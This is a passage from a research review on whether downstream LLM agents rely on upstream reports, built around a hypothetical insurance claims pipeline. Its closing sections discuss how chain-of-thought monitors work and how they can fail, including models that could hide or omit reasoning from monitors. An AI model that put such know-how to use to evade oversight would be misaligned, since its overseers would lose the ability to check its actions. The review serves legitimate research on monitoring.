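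The distance was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second, a 4.1-fold drop. Llama-3.1-8B showed a 5.6-fold drop on 20 chores. Mehta and Datta acknowledge that these drops may not mean the agents forget their plans, because the replay without the plan still includes everything the agent wrote after making it. If the agent wrote that its next step was to heat the egg, part of the plan is back in the prompt. The second measurement shows only what the original exchange still adds when its effect on the first action is held fixed. A low value could mean that the plan no longer matters, or that the agent has already copied the useful part into its later text.

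The high value at the first action is also ambiguous, because the history with the plan is longer and contains an extra exchange. The experiment had no filler or shuffled plan to separate the effects of those differences from the effect of the plan's content. The pattern didn't hold in an exploratory test of Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, where the distance grew over time.

A separate test measured success when the agent lost most of its history. There were 150 runs for each condition.

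| History available to the agent | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Everything | 56.7% |
| Instructions and the four latest messages | 22.0% |
| The same, plus the plan | 20.7% |
| The same, plus occasional reminders of the plan | 24.7% |

Keeping the plan didn't make up for losing the observations and actions, much as summaries mattered less than records to the agents with stored experience. But no condition removed only the plan, so the test can't show how much the plan contributed when the agent had its full history.

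### Judgments passed down a chain

An agent that receives another agent's judgment may also have evidence of its own. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, studied this situation using 32 cases from Taiwan's 2025 recall campaigns, in which voters decided whether to remove elected officials. In each chain, three agents judged in turn whether an official should be recalled. All three had the same background articles and official posts, and each passed its stance, confidence and reasons to the next. The chains used GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in nine combinations.

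Only the first agent saw the ten social media comments, most of which favoured recall. The comments moved the first agent's stance by +0.171, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly in favour), compared with an identical chain without comments. The second agent's stance shifted by +0.105 and the third's by +0.078. Agents chose from seven positions, so the average shift fell from about half a position to about a quarter.

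The content of the first agent's message had a large effect on the later agents' stances. With the full message, their stances differed by +0.097 from those they took when working alone from the evidence. The difference was +0.067 with the reasons but no numbers, and +0.021 with only the numerical stance and confidence. The reasons may also have revealed the first agent's conclusion, since a paragraph can make its author's position obvious without a number. The result therefore shows that the written explanation matters, but not whether the effect came from its arguments or its tone.

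Receivers followed earlier judgments more often than expected from the shrinking average. In 366 of 576 handoffs, the stance an agent received differed from the one it had taken alone. In those cases, the agent kept the received stance 58% of the time and returned exactly to its own 22% of the time. Agents kept the received stance 76% of the time when the sender was the same model and 53% when it was a different model. They did this even though the prompt described the earlier judgment as "for reference only" and asked for an independent view. The influence might have been stronger without that instruction.

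### Analysts whose reports feed a formula

A report's influence can also depend on ordinary code. In *Inside the Trading Loop*, Jia, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a trading system in which two Claude Haiku 4.5 analysts send reports to a rule-based program. One analyst scores news about individual companies, and the other assesses the economy and recommends how much to invest. The researchers replayed 119 trading days from 2026 with the analysts switched on or off.

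The simulated return was 3.1 percentage points higher than in the version without language models when the economic analyst's recommendation set the share of money held in cash, and 3.3 points higher when the program held 5% in cash every day without an analyst. The 95% intervals, from −2.4 to 17.4 and from −2.3 to 18.2, are too wide to show that either policy helped or that they were equally good. The two results are similar because the analyst recommended buying gradually on 113 of the 117 days with a usable reply, and the program translated that advice into 5% cash.

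The recommendation controlled the cash level, but it changed so rarely that a constant could replace it. It rarely changed partly because of how the request was worded. When Jia and colleagues asked for a much shorter reply, the analyst recommended holding positions on 60 of 119 days, compared with 4 of 117 under the original format, although its numerical scores remained very similar.

The company analyst accounted for about 130 of the 131 model requests on an average day, but switching it on alone never moved more than 1% of the portfolio. The program chose its ten stocks from past prices before it used the news scores, which then only slightly adjusted each stock's weight, so even an alarming report could not remove a stock from that day's selection. In a simulation with invented model scores, using the scores before selection changed the chosen stocks in 54.9% of 4,000 draws, while using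 the same scores after selection never changed them.

### Debate against a simple vote

Debating agents have no such barrier, because they read one another's answers and can revise their own. The usual evidence that this helps is that several debating agents beat a single one. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared debate with a vote among five agents that never communicate. Averaged over seven benchmarks, voting scored 76.9% with Qwen2.5-7B, and the best of nine debate settings scored 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the scores were 72.4% and 69.9%.

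With Qwen, voting's lead over that debate setting comes entirely from one test of simple arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and debate scored 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two were within 0.2 points of each other. With Llama, voting remained ahead even without the arithmetic test.

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a model in which agents treat one another's answers as votes. Suppose every agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, which gives it a 60% chance of answering correctly. For each of the five answers it then sees, including its own, it adds 1 to the matching weight. On average, three of the five will be right, which brings the weights to 9 and 6 and leaves the chance of a correct answer at 60%. In a particular debate, five right answers would raise it to 73%, and five wrong ones would lower it to 40%.

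If debate is modeled as a martingale, a process whose expected next value equals its current value, messages can change many decisions without improving the average. The model leaves out real agents' ability to judge the arguments they read. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with an analysis by Hu and colleagues, who prove that debate can beat the initial vote under different assumptions.

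*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five GPT-4o agents on 4,900 exam questions and had them reconsider the questions on which they disagreed. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they saw no messages, 46.9% when they saw one another's answers, and 50.6% when they also saw the reasoning.

The majority vote was right on 77.35% of all questions both after silent reconsideration and after full debate. Compared with silent reconsideration, debate corrected 107 group answers and made 107 others wrong, while using 57% more tokens.

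In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), agents running Ministral-3-8B that had correctly answered difficult arithmetic problems abandoned their answers 70.0% of the time after reading other agents' work.

Criticism can also leave a decision almost unchanged. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had committees of two or three agents discuss 50 opinion questions, using recent models such as GPT-5.6. Members reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of their replies when told to seek common ground, compared with 10% to 19% when told to challenge one another. They still chose the same option at the end as at the start in 92% to 97% of comparisons. The questions had no correct answer that an argument could reveal, which may explain why agents changed their answers so much less than they did on exams. Members also had little reason to switch if they mostly agreed at the start.

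The timing of a change in an agent's answer can show which text caused it. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) took cases in which an agent changed its answer and had the agent answer immediately after reading the other agents' messages, before it wrote any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, the immediate answer matched the eventual one in 65.4% of changes during debate, compared with 22.3% when the agent reconsidered alone. The gap was smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, at 52.4% and 35.4%. In many debates, the messages apparently settled the agent's answer before it wrote any reasoning.

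### Why agents neglect reports

The best-supported explanation for why agents ignore a report is that they have a direct route to the answer without it. A driving model can predict much about where a car will be in three seconds from its speed and recent path, and the agents judging recall cases could consult the evidence themselves. This explanation also fits the editing tests, in which large models followed changed grading rubrics more reliably than changed traces of code they could work through themselves. If it is right, blocking the direct route should make the report matter more. The driving experiments come close to testing this, but the main comparison lacks a model with neither vehicle data nor reasoning, so we can't tell whether the reasoning began to help once the vehicle data was gone.

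Knowledge from training can make a report redundant in the same way. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B on two sets of 100 questions that required several facts. On the first set, the agent answered 62 correctly with its original experience and 63 to 65 with altered records or summaries. On the second, it answered 48 correctly with the original experience and 43 to 47 with the altered versions. Altering the records hardly mattered, so brevity can't be the only reason agents neglect summaries. Jia and Mu found a similar contrast between exam subjects when they altered a reasoning step. The final answer was then wrong in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts, though ordinary mistakes probably again explain part of the gap.

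A third possibility is that summaries are too vague to use. The published examples support this, but the evidence from larger models is mixed. In the ExpeL framework, the model writes its own summaries, and Zhao and colleagues expected larger models to write better ones. Models from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters were all fairly insensitive to changes in the summaries. This doesn't rule out vagueness, because a larger model might write better advice but also depend on it less. Giving the same agent vague and specific advice about the same task would be a better test. Precision alone isn't enough, since the agents judging recall cases gave little weight to even a precise numerical stance when it came without reasons.

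Training can also produce reasoning that the decision doesn't need. For DriveMind, GPT-4.1 received the path the human driver later took and wrote an explanation for it. The driving model then learned to reproduce both the explanation and the path, and nothing in that training specifically penalized a path that contradicted its explanation. Song and colleagues tried to strengthen the connection between the two with reinforcement learning, which rewarded accurate positions and speeds and a reply in the required format. A model can earn all these rewards without using its reasoning, and the planning scores didn't improve.

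This can't explain every case, because GPT-4o also followed falsified speed data in the driving tests without having trained on DriveMind. It described the scene correctly, but a sideways error equal to 10% of the car's speed moved its predicted endpoint by 2.55 metres on average. Relying on the speed data may have been reasonable, since a car's speed is hard to check from still images.

For general-purpose agents, the evidence of a built-in bias is weaker. Zhao and colleagues estimated how strongly different parts of the prompt affected Qwen3 models just before their final action. Summaries scored low throughout, while the record of the current task scored highest in the later layers. But advice about how to begin a task may have influenced actions several steps before the final one, and the method estimates sensitivity from the model's gradients rather than by changing the text.

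In the trading system, none of these explanations is needed for the neglect of company news. The program's order of operations is enough.

### When reports change decisions

Reports tend to matter when they supply something the receiving agent can't easily get elsewhere. A record of a similar chore shows the agent which actions work and in what order. Replacing or scrambling such records caused some of the largest losses in these tests. Giving reasons also makes a judgment more influential, at least when the receiving agent has no strong view of its own.

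Agreement among several reports can have an even larger effect. Hao and colleagues gave GPT-4o agents four answers that supposedly came from other agents and controlled how many were correct.

| Correct answers among the four | Accuracy after reading them |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| One | 14.0% |
| Two | 61.2% |
| Three | 89.2% |

A single correct answer against three wrong ones raised accuracy by only 8.4 points, while a second correct answer added another 47.2. If stage 3 of the insurance system behaved this way, correcting one of several analysts' reports might have very little effect until another analyst agreed. The insurer would have to test this, because the experiment used GPT-4o, an old model, and gave it bare answers instead of detailed reports.

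A report's apparent source also affects its influence. Batra and colleagues found that a stated record of past accuracy affected three small models more than a professional title did. The same text also had a different influence when the researchers attributed it to the receiver instead of another agent. Moving a report under a different heading or changing its author's name could therefore alter the decision even if the facts stay the same.

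When code makes the final decision, a report is likely to have the most influence when the score is near one of the code's thresholds. When the trading program used the economic analyst's score, it averaged that score with one calculated from market data. On 13 March, the calculated score was 42.3 and the analyst's was 48.3. Their average of 45.3 crossed the threshold at 45, which lowered the cash reserve from 20% to 10%. The analyst's score changed the cash level on 31 of the 119 days, and on each of those days the calculated score was within four points of a threshold. An insurer with a similar formula would learn little from testing reports on claims far from the threshold, where even a large change in the report might not change the decision.

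## Making the decision depend on the report

If the tests show that the risk report has little effect on stage 3's decision, an insurer that wants its employees' corrections to count has to change the system. It can instruct stage 3 to follow the report, train it to do so, have ordinary code compute the decision, or withhold the claim file from stage 3. Each option makes the decision depend more on the report than the one before, so mistakes in the report also do more harm.

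### Telling the model to follow the report

Somov and colleagues tried two additions to their prompts. The milder one told the model that someone might have altered the report, and that it should trust the report over the original input if the two conflicted. The stronger one called the report "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that only its compliance counted. The scores below are the share of cases in which the decision matched the report both before and after an edit.

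| Model | Chemistry grading, standard prompt | Chemistry grading, strongest wording | Fact-checking, standard prompt | Fact-checking, strongest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Average of all twelve models | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.51 |

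The averages barely changed, but some models changed a lot. The largest model's accuracy on fact-checking fell from 40% to zero. Guessing between two verdicts would have scored higher, so the wording probably made the model's output unreadable to the scoring program. On code traces, where capable models can work out the answer on their own, the instructions made little difference, and Qwen 3 8B stayed at 0.30.

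With the strongest wording, Qwen 3 32B followed edited fact-checking reports much more often, but its accuracy without any edits fell from 72% to 58%. It may have started following mistakes in its own checklists that it had previously overruled.

The insurer can try this option in an afternoon by telling stage 3 to follow the checklist whenever the checklist and the claim file conflict. It should then repeat the test that flips checklist items on the model it actually uses, because wording that helps one model can hurt another. It should also compare accuracy on unedited claims with and without the new instruction.

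### Training the model to follow it

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem because it mainly rewards correct answers in the right format, as Han and colleagues point out. It did the same with the driving models.

Somov and colleagues instead used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt. Their prompts contained an edited report. The preferred reply followed the edit, and the rejected reply stubbornly kept the original decision. For the insurer, a prompt might contain the water-damage file with a corrected checklist, with approval as the preferred reply and refusal as the rejected one. Training minimizes

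loss = −log σ( β [ log( π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x) ) − log( π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x) ) ] )

Here *x* is the prompt, y₊ is the obedient reply and y₋ is the stubborn one. π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under a frozen copy of the original model, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the obedient reply gains probability relative to the stubborn one. The constant β, set to 0.1, controls how far the model may drift from the original.

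The table below gives the results for Qwen 3 8B before and after training. The last column is the third divided by the second, which is how often a decision that matched the original report also matched the edited one.

| Benchmark | Consistent before the edit | Consistent both times | Share that stayed consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (chemistry grading) | 0.63 → 0.86 | 0.52 → 0.73 | 83% → 85% |
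| AVeriTeC (fact-checking) | 0.72 → 0.93 | 0.31 → 0.29 | 43% → 31% |
| TabFact (tables) | 0.28 → 0.33 | 0.19 → 0.26 | 68% → 79% |
| CRUXEval (code) | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 55% → 62% |

Most of the rise from 0.52 to 0.73 on chemistry grading seems to have come from the model agreeing more often with its unedited checklists, though Somov and colleagues treat it as a large gain in following edits. In fact-checking, accuracy rose from 63% to 92% after training, but the model followed edits no more often than before. An insurer that tracked only accuracy and self-consistency would have concluded that the training had succeeded.

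Llama 3.1 8B improved by 0.03 or less on three benchmarks. On code, its score rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the result varied widely across three training runs, mainly because the model had trouble following the output format.

Swaroop, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *LIFT*, train models on free-form reasoning, where no rule fixes the right answer after an edit. Their method replaces one reasoning step with an irrelevant fact from a similar subject, rewrites the fact in the style of the original step and lets the model continue. It then scores the step by how much less likely the original answer has become:

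score = log p(answer | question, original reasoning) − log p(answer | question, altered reasoning)

A score near zero means the model ignored the change or recovered from it, and a score above 8 usually means the text had become gibberish. The method discards both kinds of example and trains the model on the rest, giving more weight to higher scores. To protect accuracy, it also adds the correct answer to the end of the higher-scoring examples.

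On school arithmetic, Qwen3-8B's average score was 1.33, compared with 0.58 for a version trained only on final answers, which means that replacing a step made the original answer about 3.8 times less likely, instead of 1.8 times. On yes-or-no questions, the score was five times as high as the comparison model's, but the factor was still only 1.6, compared with 1.1. Training only on final answers might have weakened the comparison model's use of its reasoning, so a comparison with the untrained model would help.

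When Swaroop and colleagues removed the correct answers from the training, dependence rose but accuracy fell. Qwen3-8B's dependence score on arithmetic rose to 3.14, while the share of problems it solved fell from 87% to 39%. Even with the correct answers included, Mistral-7B solved 41%, compared with 50% for its comparison model. That difference looks too large to be chance, although the paper reports no significant change in accuracy. Preparing data from 1,000 questions took about a day on one processor for the larger models, and the training took ten minutes.

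The training examples are also a concern because they show reasoning that continues from an irrelevant fact. A model could learn to follow planted errors instead of noticing them. Swaroop and colleagues warn that a model trained this way might look more faithful than it is. However, they found gains on a different test that cut the reasoning short instead of altering it.

*Why2Speak* (2026) gives a model extra reward during reinforcement learning when its correct decision depends on its reasoning. A correct decision earns 1 point, or 1.3 if the model would have decided differently with its reasoning cut short. A model could get this bonus by leaning towards the wrong decision until its last sentence, so the reward needs to be paired with a separate test that edits the reasoning.

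Jia, Benton and Easley (*Faithfulness as Information Flow*, 2026) keep the reward the same but change how the model learns from it. In one method, only the written reasoning tokens contribute directly to updates to the model's weights. They trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on mathematics problems without hints, then added wrong hints to new problems. The model followed the hints about as often as one with ordinary training, but when it did, its reasoning included the hint about 90% of the time. This helps an auditor understand why a claim failed, but doesn't show that an employee could change the outcome by editing the reasoning.

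The insurer could build training pairs from old claims, each with an original and an edited checklist. After training, it should test edits unlike those in the pairs, such as changes to other checklist items or to prose, because stage 3 may have learned only to recognize one kind of correction. It should also remeasure the noise floor, because training has changed the model.

### Letting code compute the decision

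When a fixed rule connects the checklist to the decision, a function can apply it instead of stage 3. Somov and colleagues had eight of their models pass the report to such a function. For example, the model wrote out a list of true and false values, and the function returned the grade. The gap between the two consistency scores then fell below 0.03 in most comparisons. The exceptions were mostly small models that had trouble copying the report correctly. On chemistry grading, Gemma 2 2B still had a gap of 0.26.

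In general, they take this result as evidence that models had struggled to apply the rule, but on code they take it as evidence that capable models had bypassed the trace and worked out the answer themselves. Either explanation may be true. The function removes both the difficult calculation and the opportunity to bypass the trace, so the result can't show which is right.

The code computes the decision from whatever the model passes on, so the test now measures how accurately the model copies the report. A small gap therefore reflects the change to the system more than the model's habits, and doesn't show that the model has learned to rely on reports. An employee correcting a checklist may only care that the corrections affect the decision.

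| Benchmark | Average accuracy when the model decides | Average accuracy when code decides |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 28% | 29% |
| Fact-checking | 59% | 50% |
| Tables | 49% | 28% |
| Code | 40% | 30% |

Accuracy fell on the three benchmarks where models could often reach the answer from the input. When a model wrote a faulty query about a table, it could still look at the table and give the right verdict, but the function ran the query as written. Some of the loss may also come from badly written function calls.

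The insurer can go further than this experiment and have the code read stage 2's checklist directly, with no model in between. Stage 3 would then only write the letter to the customer. To test this, the insurer should flip each checklist item in turn and confirm that the score changes by the right amount, which would catch a program that misreads a field. It should also test edits to the prose around the checklist, because if the code reads only the checklist, employees' corrections to the prose won't change the score.

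Stage 2 still fills in the checklist and has the whole claim file, so it could decide on a refusal first and then mark the items that justify it. The employee's edit would still work, but the checklist would not accurately describe how the system reached its decision.

### Giving the last stage only the report

Many decisions don't follow a formula, so a model has to make them. The insurer can still prevent stage 3 from basing its decision directly on the claim file by withholding the file from it.

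In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write its reasoning and then answer with the question removed. They trained a second version the same way but left the question in.

| Test | Before training | Question kept | Question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 19.6% | 63.3% | 57.1% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1% | 78.6% | 79.9% |
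| MMLU (exams in many subjects) | 21.4% | 68.7% | 55.5% |
| SVAMP (short word problems) | 18.0% | 43.3% | 42.3% |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0% | 97.0% | 98.0% |

Removing the question lowered scores by 3.6 points on average, but by 13 points on MMLU. It also made the answers more sensitive to errors in the reasoning. When Viteri and colleagues deleted or garbled parts of the reasoning, the version without the question lost 25 points more than the other on school science, and about 5 points more on school arithmetic. It lost slightly less than the other when adding fifteen numbers. Both versions probably needed their written sums for that task, since neither could add that many numbers in one step.

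The main danger is that the report leaves something out. *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (Berthon and van der Schaar, 2025) used one model to summarize a pupil's answers and another to predict the pupil's later answers from that summary alone. In a test with simulated pupils, GPT-4o predicted 98% of answers correctly when given a perfect summary, so the weak point was writing the summary. One simulated pupil forgot to carry when adding, but the summary missed this and described the pupil as excellent at addition, which would mislead any model that read only the summary.

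In the insurance system, the claim file might contain a note from the plumber explaining that the invoice date is a typing error. If stage 2 leaves the note out, stage 3 can't find it. The insurer can estimate this loss by having experts decide a sample of claims from the full files, then checking how often stage 3 agrees with them when it has the file and when it doesn't.

In image recognition, the loss can be large. A concept bottleneck model first predicts features that people can name, such as black wings, and then uses those features to predict a label, such as a bird's species. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, gave such models only 22 features, too few to tell the birds apart. A model that used only these features identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 additional, unnamed values identified 73.3%.

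Espinosa Zarlenga argues for keeping the extra route and training the model to respond to edits despite it. During training, the method sets the named features to their correct values and penalizes the model if it then predicts the wrong species. Models with extra routes had barely responded to corrections before, but this training made them respond without reducing their accuracy. This compromise is attractive when the report can't cover everything. But the named features still explain only part of each prediction, so a customer who successfully disputes every point in the report could still be refused.

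### Information in the wording

Even without the file, stage 3 may base its decision on something other than the facts stated in the report. In a concept bottleneck model, the first part may give black wings a probability of 0.81 for one species and 0.83 for another, and the second part can learn to use that difference to identify the species. Researchers call this leakage. Restricting the features to yes or no limits the extra information they can carry, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) still finds some leakage. One possible reason is that a model can mark a feature as present because the species usually has it, even if the photograph doesn't show it.

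*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that leakage may also cause a correct human edit to lower accuracy, because the edit replaces a value that carried hidden information with one that carries only its intended meaning.

Prose has far more room for hints about the decision than a list of features does. A report that begins "the customer reports a leak" and one that begins "the claimant alleges a leak" state nearly the same fact, but the second hints at refusal. An employee who corrects the invoice date might leave that hint in without noticing it.

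Cagliyan, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026), in *Caption Bottleneck Models*, try to prevent leakage in a system that classifies images from written captions alone. They don't train the model that writes the captions, so it can't develop a private code with the classifier. They also replace the names of classes and broader categories with a neutral phrase such as "the object". They describe the result as free of leakage by construction, which seems too strong. A model that recognizes a robin may choose words that suit robins, and those words stay in the caption after the name is removed.

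Viteri and colleagues had more reason to worry about a private code, because they trained the same model to write the reasoning and to read it. They penalized reasoning that strayed too far from the original model's style, then checked whether other models could use it. During training, the reasoning became more useful to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model. This is good evidence against an elaborate code, but it can't rule out loaded words, which any model can read, or reasoning written to fit an answer the model had already reached.

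*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a more direct check, which predicts the label from the features least related to it, once using the model's values for those features and once using the true ones. If the model's values predict the label better, they contain information about the label that the true values don't. The insurer could run a similar check on a part of the report that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the description of the building. If a simple classifier can predict refusals much better from that description than from the plain facts about the building, the wording contains extra information about the decision.

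After withholding the file, the insurer should first swap in another customer's claim file once stage 2 has finished. If decisions change by more than the noise floor, stage 3 is still getting the file, perhaps through a search tool or an old conversation. Next, the insurer should repeat the edits that reverse the report's conclusion. Finally, it can use code to put the report's stated facts into a fixed template and run stage 3 on that. If many decisions change, stage 3 was using something in the prose besides those facts, which could be legitimate nuance or a loaded phrase.

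The recommendation at the end of the report needs a separate test, because stage 3 might copy it and ignore the reasons. Correcting the invoice date would then not change the decision unless the employee also changed the recommendation. Removing the recommendation before stage 3 sees the report would make the decision depend more on the reasons.

### When the report is wrong

If stage 3 always follows the report, it will also repeat the report's errors. Suppose 6 in every 100 reports contain an error that would change the decision, and stage 3 currently catches half of them by checking the file. Making stage 3 always follow the report would raise the number of wrong decisions from 3 to 6 per 100, unless someone corrects the reports first.

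The check therefore has to happen earlier. In *Verify Before You Commit*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) have an agent audit its reasoning for problems such as missing assumptions, contradictions and circular arguments before it acts. The agent then repairs only the faulty steps and repeats the audit. With Llama 3.1 8B, this method answered 43.7% of HotpotQA questions exactly right, compared with 38.3% for ordinary chain of thought and 43.1% for a debate between agents. Yuan and colleagues call reasoning faithful when the evidence supports it, so their method makes a report more trustworthy without making the decision depend on it. An obedient stage 3 already depends on the report, so it needs the report to be trustworthy.

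The insurer's auditing model would compare the risk report with the claim file before stage 3 runs and write any corrections into the report, where employees can see them. Employees should make their own changes after the audit, or the auditing model may reverse them. The insurer should then plant errors in a sample of reports, run every stage from the audit onwards, and count how many of the errors reach the customer. It should test the whole system because repairing one stage can make the final result worse, as it did with the retail agent's router.

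## What a reader of the reports can conclude

An insurer that makes none of these changes can still learn from its reports. How much it can learn depends on whether its employees want to detect a wrong decision, explain a decision to a customer, or change a decision by correcting the report.

| Use of the report | Must stage 3 use the report? | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a wrong decision | No | Whether reviewers find more wrong decisions with the report than without it |
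| Explaining a decision | Yes, and the report must include everything else that mattered | Whether the decision changes with the stated reasons and with anything the report leaves out |
| Changing a decision | Yes, for the kind of edit in question | Whether the decision follows such edits |

Correcting the report changes nothing for the customer if stage 3 doesn't use it. Even if stage 3 does use it, the report may be a poor explanation of the decision. For example, stage 3 might refuse high-risk claims only from certain postcodes. Reversing the risk rating would then change some decisions, but a customer who read the report would not learn that the postcode mattered.

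### Detecting a wrong decision

Comparing the report with the final decision can reveal more of stage 3's mistakes if stage 3 ignores the report. Suppose the report's recommendation is wrong in 10% of claims, and stage 3, working only from the claim file, is also wrong in 10%. If the errors are independent, the two disagree in 18% of claims, and checking those claims would uncover 90% of stage 3's mistakes. If stage 3 always copied the recommendation, there would be no disagreements to check. Real errors overlap, especially when one model writes both texts, so 90% is optimistic.

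*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports many errors that a comparison like this could catch. The agents analyse data from industrial projects and must first check that the data are fit for each analysis, for instance that a gauge measures consistently. If a check fails, the agent should stop or take another route. For every failed check, the benchmark includes a case at the same point in the same workflow where the data pass.

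Across 13 models, agents took the right route 92% of the time when the check passed and 19% of the time when it failed. Agents correctly reported a failed check in 272 cases but still took the wrong route in 201 of them. In 174 of those 201, the failed check was already in the record when the agent ran the analysis that the failure ruled out.

Such an analysis may do no harm if the final report leaves out the result. Quality-control experts therefore reviewed how the reports handled 40 failed checks, without knowing which agents had written the reports. The agents had taken the wrong route in 32 of these cases. In 17 of the 32, the report contained a conclusion that the failed check ruled out or recommended an action that it disqualified. In the other 15, the report left out the invalid result or used a substitute that the experts accepted. After weighting the sample to represent all the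 decisions, Peng and colleagues estimate that reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the failed checks, with a 95% interval from 31% to 61%.

The checks had little effect on what the agents did next, but a reviewer who compared the checks with the final report could have caught many of these errors, which someone reading only the conclusions could have missed. An automated version of this review would also need testing, because three language models that repeated the experts' task agreed only moderately with the experts.

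Interpreting a reviewer's success also requires a baseline. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model exam questions with a false hint that a Stanford professor favoured a wrong answer. GPT-5.4 then read the question, reasoning, answer and answer key, and correctly identified whether the hint had changed the answer in all 22 cases. A rule based only on the final answer would have been equally accurate, because the model gave the hinted answer in every changed case and the right answer in the others. This result therefore doesn't show that reading the reasoning helped.

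Their other experiment shows that a reviewer can have all the relevant information and still fail. Three OpenAI models judged the DeepSeek model's analyses of security flaws in code, given the code and a reference answer. Their majority verdict matched the human label for 42% of 59 analyses. Calling every analysis correct would have matched 53%. In one case, the OpenAI models accepted a technically impossible explanation. But Li and colleagues deliberately included a high proportion of cases that the automated reviewers got wrong, so 42% probably understates how well such reviewers would do on ordinary cases.

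### Explaining a decision

Hsu and colleagues' study of Taiwan's recall campaigns shows how much an explanation can leave out. They had GPT-4.1 compare each of the first agents' reasons with the ten social media comments the agents had read, to see whether the reasons revealed the comments' influence. GPT-4.1 counted a comment's claim as restated only if it could quote the relevant passage from the reason. Sharing the comments' general view didn't count, nor did an argument that the agent could have taken from the official evidence.

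Only 14 of the 288 reasons (4.9%) restated a claim from the comments. The agents that wrote the other 95.1% still shifted towards removing the official by 0.147 on average, compared with 0.171 for the whole group. These averages imply a shift of about 0.64 in the 14 cases with a restated claim, almost two positions on the seven-point scale. An auditor who searched the reasons for restated claims would have found some of the most strongly affected agents but missed about four fifths of the total shift.

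The reasons also became more negative in tone, from −0.032 to −0.128 on a scale from −1 to +1. Hsu and colleagues conclude that the comments influenced the agents through tone rather than argument. But an agent that favours removing an official will probably write about that official more negatively, so the change in tone may be a result of the shift towards removal rather than its cause. The comments might also have led the agents to draw on different facts in the official evidence, which GPT-4.1 would not have counted. Hsu and colleagues detected the influence, whatever its mechanism, by comparing the results with those of a second run without the comments.

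Comparing many texts can reveal patterns that a reader would not notice in one. Macar and colleagues found that when a model had received a hint about the answer, the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often in its reasoning, which suggests that it reconsidered less.

They also had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés differed only in the name and email address. Models almost never give ethnicity or gender as a reason for such decisions, so Macar and colleagues sorted the sentences in the reasoning by meaning, measured how each category changed the chance of an interview, and compared how often it appeared for different names. Remarks that an applicant was overqualified made rejection much more likely. If a model made such remarks more often about one group of applicants, each rejection would still come with an ordinary reason. The insurer could look for similar patterns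 by submitting the same claims with different postcodes and comparing the reports and decisions.

### The dispute over reading a model's reasoning

Researchers disagree about how far people can rely on a model's private chain of thought. Some, including Barez and colleagues in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2025), warn that plausible text can omit or misrepresent what produced the answer, so trusting it gives false assurance. According to Li and colleagues, that paper found that roughly a quarter of the chain-of-thought papers it surveyed treated written reasoning as evidence that a model is interpretable, with a higher share in fields such as medicine and autonomous systems.

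Others argue that written reasoning can help catch misbehaviour even if it isn't a faithful explanation. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) distinguishes reasoning that rationalizes an answer from reasoning that computes it. If a task is too hard for the model to do without writing, the text must contain some of the work, and a monitor can check it for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues (2025) call this kind of monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity" and treat tests of faithfulness as an indirect measure of how well it works.

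The two sides partly address different questions, since the first is mainly concerned with explanation and the second with detection. But they also disagree about how much safety can depend on the text. The answer depends on which tasks require written reasoning and whether a model can disguise reasoning that it needs. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) challenges the second side's argument even for tasks that require written reasoning.

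OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitoring model answered questions about what Astra had done, based on Astra's reasoning, its actions or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better overall than monitors that saw only actions. But Astra's reasoning revealed less than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because it was shorter and more often empty.

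Astra could also do many more tasks without written reasoning than earlier models could. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of the tasks it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. The argument from necessity will therefore probably apply to fewer tasks as models improve.

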